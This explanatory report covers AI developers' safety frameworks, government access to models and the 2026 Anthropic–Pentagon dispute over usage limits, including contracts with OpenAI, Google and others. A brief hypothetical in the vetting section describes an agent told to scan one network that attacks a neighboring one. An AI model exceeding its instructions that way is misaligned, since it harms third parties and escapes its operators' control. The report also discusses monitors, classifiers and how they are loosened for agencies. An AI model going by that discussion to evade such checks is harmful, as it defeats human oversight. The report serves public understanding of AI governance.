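Anthropic's policy does not mention classified networks and has no exemption for government customers. It lets Anthropic exempt "trusted users" from the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, but leaves open whether a government agency can qualify. The Responsible Scaling Officer must review major contracts for consistency with the policy, presumably including a large one with the Pentagon.

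Anthropic's risk reports must cover models that it has deployed publicly and some that it uses internally, but a model supplied only to intelligence agencies fits neither category. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security customers that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The company said it had tested them as rigorously as its other models. But Anthropic's policy does not clearly require it to publish a risk analysis of such models, and any analysis it did publish could omit material protected by a contract or secrecy rule.

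OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model that the company plans to deploy externally, including to governments. For some customers, OpenAI may use lighter safeguards based on "trust-based access", the argument that the people who receive a model will not use it to cause severe harm. Switching off a cyber classifier for a defense ministry could count as a significant change in deployment conditions and require a new assessment. The framework's main sections discuss classified information only in connection with nuclear weapons and do not explain how OpenAI would check its safeguards on a network it cannot see.

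xAI was the most direct about giving governments more. Its 2025 framework provided that the full functionality of a future Grok, its main model, might be available only to trusted parties, partners and government agencies. Google and Meta had no separate rule for government customers.

A developer can reasonably argue for lighter safeguards for agencies. Many classifiers exist because a developer does not know who its users are, and an agency's analysts are easier to identify than anonymous subscribers. In an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, the company proposed to vet partners for trustworthiness and for the benefits of their intended use, to make up for the safeguards it adjusted.

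However, vetting addresses only some of the dangers. It can keep a model away from a criminal gang, but it does much less to stop an authorized official from misusing it. Vetting the operator also does nothing to stop a model from exceeding its instructions, as when an agent is told to scan one network and attacks a neighboring one.

### How developers grant access to cyber models

Attackers and defenders may send a model the same request, so developers decide what to allow partly by who is asking. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber. Individual security professionals join by verifying their identity, and companies apply on behalf of their teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do defensive work.

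OpenAI kept tighter control of Astra. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it said that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak program. A bank's security team might therefore use Astra to explain a known flaw and suggest a fix, but need separate approval to have it write a working attack.

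In April 2026, Anthropic initially released Claude Mythos Preview only to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The program, called Project Glasswing, let them find and repair flaws before models of similar ability became common. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards.

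The two companies' methods have much the same effect. OpenAI varies what one model will do for different users, while Anthropic gives the versions different names. Either way, the model's underlying abilities are the same, and a customer's access depends on the model's safeguards and the developer's judgment of the customer. Separate names make it easier, though, for an agency to specify in a contract which version it is buying.

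Much less is known about government access, some of which is for testing and some for operations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found that it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. Axios reported the same month, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. At the time, the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was still in open conflict with Anthropic.

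These cases don't show which safeguards the developers removed for the agencies, or whether the NSA was using the model to protect its own systems or to enter foreign ones.

A developer can also delay a model for everyone. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). A pause in general release may still allow selected customers, including governments, to get a model first.

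### When the law requires a framework

Developers adopted these frameworks voluntarily, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for later regulation in California, New York and the European Union. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a framework and follow it if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still choose their own thresholds, so a company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments to violate.

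Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. Under SB 53, catastrophic risks include a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, if the attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's legal framework therefore has to cover cyberattacks, although its Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for them.

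When OpenAI published its own legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). But the new document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. OpenAI probably included these tiers because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as a risk that developers must assess.

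A developer can also commit to less in a legal document than in a voluntary one. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment, one of the criticisms thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If he is right, Anthropic could break a promise about internal use made only in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the framework it wrote for California.

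New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California generally allows.

In the European Union, duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and those that sign the code of practice agree to write a safety framework and give it to the EU's AI Office. They don't have to publish the full framework, just a summary if that would help reduce those risks. The Commission can fine a developer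 or order it to restrict or withdraw a model, a stronger power than California's fines.

These laws only partly cover military and intelligence work. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, though a general-purpose model that a developer also sells to the public remains subject to the Act. California's SB 53 excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a term negotiated with the Pentagon could override a developer's duty under state law.

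## How did developers' limits enter Pentagon contracts, and why did Anthropic's deal break down?

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of AI across the armed forces, awarded the contracts and wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows" for combat, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). In these workflows, a model carries out a series of steps with little supervision.

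Less than eight months later, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The limits predated the July agreement and had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude since March 2025, mostly through other companies' contracts.

### What the July 2025 agreements contained

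The $200 million was a ceiling, so the Pentagon did not have to spend it all. The contracts paid for prototypes and ran for two years, as Bowden (2025) reported in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*. A month earlier, the Pentagon had announced a $200 million prototype contract with OpenAI, according to TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI*. The Pentagon's notice called that award an "other transaction" agreement.

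Congress allows this form of contract for research and prototypes. Most federal procurement rules do not apply to it, so the parties can negotiate many terms that are fixed in advance in an ordinary purchase. A successful prototype can also lead to a production contract without a new competition, under certain conditions. The other three agreements probably took the same form, though CDAO said only that it had used its "organic acquisition authority". Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, which are separate pieces of paid work.

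Anthropic's early work under its agreement was modest. In the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that opened its lawsuit against the government, Anthropic says it agreed to help the Pentagon find uses for Claude and eventually to design a prototype service.

More detail emerged in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a much closer collaboration than a sale of software.

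Under all four agreements, the Pentagon may give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies work through simulated situations in tabletop exercises. The stated aim is to refine the models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

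The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection is strongest for risks that could cost a company sales. But a developer usually knows before anyone else what its next model can do, so the Pentagon would probably want the developer's forecasts even if it also paid for independent tests.

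The published extracts reveal little about use limits. The Intercept quotes no clause from the July 2025 agreements that forbids a particular use. There may have been one, because the government redacted so much and a supplier's policy may have been a separate document. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts.

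The status of some pages is in doubt. OpenAI and the Pentagon say a version with a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" was only a draft, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, argues that the documents cast doubt on the companies' red lines, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed contracts covering "autonomous systems" long before they publicly refused to support autonomous weapons. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the phrase is too broad to confirm it. An autonomous system can be a supply truck or a program that sorts maintenance records, and neither company had ruled those out.

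### How a usage policy becomes binding

A contract can incorporate a usage policy by reference, meaning it names the policy and requires the customer to follow it. The parties then have to settle which version applies, because if the customer must follow every later revision, the developer can tighten the limits without the customer's agreement. The parties can avoid this by writing the limits into the contract itself, for instance as a named prohibition, which forbids a stated use even if the law permits it.

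Limits can also come through a reseller or contractor, as they did for most of the Pentagon's work with Claude. The companies that ran the platforms had agreed to Anthropic's policy for military users. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of the later talks, acknowledged the arrangement in a memo that referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

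A contract can conflict with a usage policy it incorporates. Suppose the contract permits "all lawful uses" but the policy forbids tracking people without their consent, and the Pentagon wants to track a foreign official through his phone, which the law allows. Many contracts settle such conflicts with an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents. In ordinary federal purchases of commercial products, the standard clause has long ranked the description of what the agency is buying, along with several mandatory terms, above the supplier's software licence. That clause does not automatically apply to an other transaction agreement, so the parties have to write their own ranking.

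If they haven't, a court would turn to the general rules for interpreting contracts, two of which conflict here. Specific terms usually outweigh general ones, which favors the ban on tracking, but terms negotiated for the deal usually outweigh standard forms, which favors "all lawful uses". A developer that wants to be sure of a limit therefore needs it written into the contract as an exception.

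*A Tale of Three Contracts*, by thezvi, suggests that both sides believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal for a developer to build in refusals of lawful and otherwise safe requests. It also argues that limits on use are entirely ordinary in defense contracts. But Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar quoted in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls setting such limits "regulation by contract" and doubts that it is well suited to questions like surveillance and autonomous weapons.

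### Claude Gov and its limits

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's national security models, which it developed with feedback from the agencies. Anthropic says the models are more proficient in critical languages and can analyze complex cybersecurity data. They can also work with documents marked "Top Secret".

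*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic in August, gives the best account of the limits on Claude Gov. Much of that account rests on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, but the government did not dispute them.

Anthropic's policy for military users was looser than its public one. By January 2026, the military policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic's public help page, dated two months later, listed much narrower exceptions.

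The full text of the military policy is not public. Anthropic says the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which it describes as killing without human oversight. But *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* quotes an Anthropic declaration that the policy "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" both uses. The original terms may therefore have covered them through general bans on weapons and surveillance. If so, the two uses may have been given separate clauses only when Anthropic offered to give up most of its other restrictions.

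Anthropic could not enforce the policy by technical means. Unlike the safety systems on its commercial service, Claude Gov's monitor only scores prompts for risk and cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". That description partly conflicts with Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), which reported that Anthropic also enforced its two restrictions through safeguards built into Claude. Claude Gov may still have refused some requests because of its training, but the court had better evidence about how the military version worked.

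The court found no evidence that the Pentagon had objected to Anthropic's policy before the dispute. While the policy's limits were in force, the Pentagon's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and then cleared it to support Top Secret work.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Anthropic, the Pentagon later extended this demand to every existing and future deployment.

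The Intercept gives a different starting point for the talks, a follow-up deal to put Claude on classified networks. Both accounts can be true if the talks grew to cover both issues. However, Claude was already running on classified networks through contractors, so the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to loosen the terms of a service the military already used.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to select and kill people without human oversight. On surveillance, he was also concerned about the law, which he said "was not written to address" what AI makes possible. Better models could weaken the objection to autonomous warfare, but they would make the legal problem worse.

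On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by issuing an AI strategy. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its priority projects, the powers it gave officials to remove barriers and its requirements for access to data. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth called for models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days, until about July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

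The strategy made it harder for Michael to compromise, because Anthropic's exceptions would now depart from a rule that Hegseth had just announced for all suppliers.

### The negotiation by email

Michael and Amodei argued and exchanged draft clauses by email from December 4 to March 4. The Next Web (2026) quotes some of the messages from the court record. Michael called Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offered the company "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei objected that US law permits some domestic surveillance, so a promise to act lawfully would not rule it out. He also thought the Pentagon's draft removed his red lines altogether.

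Anthropic and the Pentagon also disagreed about weapons. Michael wrote that the Pentagon recognized no distinction between offensive and defensive ones. Anthropic did, and NBC News reported on February 25 that the company would let the military use Claude for missile defense. A defensive system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which leaves little time for a person to approve each shot. Anthropic could accept this use and still refuse to let Claude choose human targets. But the Pentagon would then have had to decide for each weapon whether Anthropic's limits allowed it to use Claude.

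The two sides give conflicting accounts of how exceptions would have worked. In a March 2 memo, Michael wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a December 4 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross a red line. Anthropic says its policy gave it no special ability to control or second-guess military operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had sought any restrictions beyond that policy.

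Michael's concern was still understandable. If he described the December offer accurately, an officer who wanted an exception during an operation would have needed a company's consent. But without the offer, the use would have been forbidden. Anthropic had no technical means of blocking the officer in either case, so the "veto" that Hegseth later complained of would have been a contractual right.

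By February 15, Amodei was trying to clear up misunderstandings. In an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*, he told Michael that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language".

### The Venezuela operation

The military's use of Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro added to the tension. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* and To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) report that Claude was among the few models available on classified systems, largely through Palantir's Maven platform. Neither article describes what Claude did in the operation.

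Michael later cited such an incident as a reason to distrust Anthropic. He wrote that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although the existing terms clearly permitted the use. In a court declaration, he traced this to an unnamed Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. The court does not name the operation, but it was probably the Maduro raid, after which Anthropic reportedly asked how its systems were being deployed.

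Amodei says Anthropic never objected to any particular operation, and the government did not dispute that he told the Pentagon this before it acted against the company. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. The record doesn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the legality of the operation or something else. A supplier could reasonably ask about any of these, especially when it cannot see how the customer uses its product. But even a question from a supplier might make a commander in the middle of an operation doubt that the product would remain available.

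### The ultimatum and the last offers

The dispute was public by February. Amodei had called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies" in a January essay, and Hegseth had said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Axios quoted a Pentagon source who said the department would make Anthropic "pay a price" for forcing it to find another supplier.

Michael accused Anthropic of leaking the negotiations. According to Pirate Wires, he believed the company did so to recruit OpenAI's researchers and win over customers who disliked President Trump. He found it suspicious that the leaks concerned only autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, when the two sides had discussed much else. A simpler explanation is that these were the main points still in dispute, since Anthropic had already conceded most of the other restrictions.

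Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and later described the meeting to the court. The government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it.

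He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defense needs.

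Anthropic argues that these threats contradict each other, because the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The Pentagon's reliance on Claude could explain both threats, since it gave the Pentagon reason to fear losing the model and to force Anthropic to keep supplying it. But a supply chain risk designation is for suppliers that might sabotage a system, not ones that might withdraw. Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being insecure.

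Both sides say they made concessions in the last days of the talks. Michael told CBS News on February 26 that the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge in writing both its own policies on autonomous weapons and the laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. He said it had also invited Anthropic to join its AI ethics board. Anthropic replied that the new language made virtually no progress because it came with legal wording that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

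The Pentagon offered to restate rules that already bound it, some of which it could later change, but Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to uses the law allowed.

In a public statement the same day, Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demand. He said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic preferred to keep serving it with the two safeguards in place. He promised to help with the transition if the Pentagon chose another supplier, as he had already offered several times in private.

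One proposal may have left the two sides very close to a deal. According to an internal memo by Amodei, as summarized by Coinlive, the Pentagon proposed near the end of the talks to remove a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". Anthropic saw this clause as a core protection against mass domestic surveillance. It would presumably have covered commercially available information, including location records. Amodei had warned in his public statement that AI could combine such records with people's browsing history and social connections into a detailed picture of any American's life.

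If Coinlive's summary is right, surveillance was still a real obstacle after weeks of drafting, and the dispute over it had narrowed to a single clause. But the summary is secondhand, and the memo gives only Amodei's side. Michael's explanation in Pirate Wires was that Anthropic "just couldn't get there".

### The orders of February 27 and what followed

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and other agencies that already depended on it six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time.

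A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even in work unrelated to defense. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military and called his decision final. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

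Anthropic had accepted that the Pentagon was free to end a contract, but the orders went far beyond that. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and by the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had refused a request to authorize it.

The written justification came later, in a four-page memo of March 2 in which Michael described how a manageable negotiation had become an "unacceptable national security threat". He cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, the alleged approval role, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and its questions about a military operation. He also claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect, and the court found that Anthropic had no access to models once the Pentagon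 had deployed them.

Michael kept negotiating after Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter that evening.

The email makes it hard to believe that Michael saw Anthropic as a likely saboteur, and Judge Lin made much the same point. The email is easier to explain if the designation was meant partly as leverage, or as punishment for a public quarrel. The parties still dispute this in court. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation in August, but a month later the D.C. Circuit upheld a designation under a separate law, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

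Replacing Claude took longer than the six months Trump had allowed. By February, contractors such as Palantir had already built Claude deeply into defense work, according to Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). On September 11, about two weeks after the deadline, the Pentagon was still preparing to move the last of its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

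## What did OpenAI, Google, xAI and the other suppliers agree to?

By early March 2026, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had signed contracts to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks, although thezvi noted that neither company's models were ready for those networks yet. Google signed in April, and the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers on May 1. As far as is publicly known, all of them accepted some version of the "all lawful purposes" clause that Anthropic had refused, but their terms differed. Only OpenAI has published any of its contract's wording.

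### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI signed and announced its agreement on February 27 and published a page explaining it the next day. There, OpenAI lists three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems that score citizens. OpenAI also quotes six sentences from the contract, and these sentences are narrower than the red lines.

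The first sentence lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The second bars the Pentagon from letting the system "independently direct" autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that a person must approve under the same rules. The second sentence therefore does not require human control or approval unless a law, regulation or policy already does.

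Directive 3000.09, the main policy on autonomous weapons, is fairly loose. It calls for "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack, as The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words* points out. The third sentence OpenAI quotes repeats the directive's requirement that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment.

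Only that third sentence gives the directive's date. The sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so it gives less support to OpenAI's claim that later rule changes would not loosen the contract.

The other three sentences concern intelligence and policing. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and other listed rules, including directives requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, a restriction worded "as consistent with these authorities". It may use the system for domestic law enforcement only as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit. That act, passed in 1878, generally keeps the army out of civilian policing.

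OpenAI said on the same page that its contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance from lawful use. None of the six sentences it quoted does so in those words. The company may have meant the ban on "unconstrained monitoring" or a clause it did not quote.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the hurried deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and on March 2 OpenAI announced two more sentences. The first provides that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used" to carry out domestic surveillance of Americans. The second records the Pentagon's understanding that this restriction prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

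The addition matters because the original six sentences did not mention purchased data. An officer who buys an American's phone location records to follow her would now seem to break the contract, even if the purchase is legal. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make other cases less clear. An officer might buy a file of every phone that passed through a foreign port, including those of some American sailors. If he has the model search the whole file for smuggling patterns, he is probably not deliberately tracking the sailors.

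OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Neither of the quoted sentences contains that promise, and The Intercept wrote in March that it was unclear whether any binding text did. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had promised to explain the terms more fully, but later told someone on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language". She added that she would want to work with the NSA under the right safeguards, so OpenAI may not intend the exclusion to last.

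### What remains unpublished

OpenAI's page quotes eight sentences of the contract. It only paraphrases several other important terms, including OpenAI's control of the safety stack, the role of its staff with security clearances and its right to terminate the contract over a violation. The page also says that the models will not run on edge devices, which are computers at the point of use, such as a processor inside a drone. Without the wording of the clauses, outsiders cannot tell how firm these commitments are or what exceptions they have.

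Some of the terms may not have existed yet. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said on March 4 that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The parties had set aside three months to settle questions including the technical safety mechanisms and specific uses.

In its lawsuit, The Intercept obtained a document labelled P00003, which updates OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. It requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government agreed to a version of P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6.

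A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the released version was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the "minimal refusal rates" wording and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon says the phrase appears in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. As of September 8, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon had produced the correct version. The February 27 agreement has a section with the same heading on Mission Models, but the government blacked out all of its text.

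A mix-up over drafts is plausible, since negotiators exchange many versions of a contract. But The Intercept had asked only for executed documents, and nothing on the released pages marked them as drafts.

The draft is awkward for OpenAI, even though it was rejected, because Mulligan wrote in a March post that the Pentagon "was not asking us to modify how our models behave" (quoted in Glover, 2026, *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*). She said OpenAI could build in whatever refusals it wanted, as long as it did not try to govern military operations through a usage policy. But if OpenAI's account of the draft is right, the Pentagon had asked for models that refused less. Mulligan may have been describing only the last round of talks.

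A model with fewer refusals could still have safeguards. The public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes, and a military customer would probably want at least some such refusals removed. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks the phrase likely means "little or no safeguards".

### Google's amendment

On Monday, April 27, at 4 p.m., Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal. Google told Bloomberg that it had amended an existing contract and would provide access through an API, which lets the customer's software send requests to a model.

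The Information, a technology news site, reported the detailed terms, citing one person familiar with the agreement. Reuters said in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify them. A separate source confirmed to Axios that the deal covers "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

The Information gives the scope of Google's agreement as "any lawful government purpose". The parties also agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes: mass surveillance at home, and autonomous weapons, including their "target selection". The clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the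 government asks.

Google's sentence on intended use is broader than OpenAI's published clauses in one respect. It covers choosing a target, the step before directing a weapon at it, which OpenAI's clauses do not mention. But Google's wording is much weaker. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that the phrase means only that such uses would be unwelcome, and that the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead.

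It is also unclear whether the clause's last few words, on human oversight, apply to both mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If they do, Google has not objected even in principle to domestic mass surveillance with appropriate human oversight. Google's public reply has the same ambiguity. A spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "consensus" against using AI for "domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight". Google thus restated the substance of the clause but did not claim any power to enforce it. In another statement, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security.

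Google's duty to adjust its filters is the clearest difference between its deal and OpenAI's. If a classifier blocks an analyst's summary of intercepted messages about nerve agents, OpenAI can decide whether to loosen it, but Google, on the reported terms, has to help the Pentagon do so. The word "help" might leave Google some influence over how the classifier is loosened, but probably not over whether it is. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage" and had relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

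Google did keep control over what its own engineers build. In February it had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Tom's Hardware. A company can turn down a project without a special contract clause, but once it has supplied a general-purpose model, the customer can start new projects without asking it.

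### xAI and the agreements of May 1

Much less is known about xAI's agreement. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, like OpenAI, accepted use on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" before Google did. The Pentagon's May announcement lists SpaceX instead of xAI because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February.

That announcement covers agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The networks are at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a label for more sensitive systems.

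Press reports differ on the number of companies. The emailed version of the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026) lists seven, and DW and other outlets reported that number. The version on the department's website lists eight, including Oracle. Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement, "for lawful use", on the same day and quoted Emil Michael welcoming it, so the Pentagon probably added the company after sending out the first version. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) gives six because it counts Google separately, as the press had already reported Google's deal.

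Google's reported terms, signed days before the eight Pentagon deals were announced, differed from OpenAI's on the filters and on the wording of the limits. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* nevertheless assumes that the other seven companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI, which had asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI lab.

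The companies also supply different things. Oracle's announcement describes infrastructure on which the Pentagon can run "any model", so its agreement may have little to do with how a model responds to requests. Reflection, a startup, makes open models. If the Pentagon runs its own copy of one, Reflection has no safety stack to control.

The Pentagon has not explained how OpenAI's May agreement relates to its February contract. The Washington Examiner reported that the new agreement let the military extend its use of OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools to everyday operations. That could mean new terms or more uses under the old ones. In July, OpenAI restated its three red lines as limits in its existing contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the company evidently believes they still apply.

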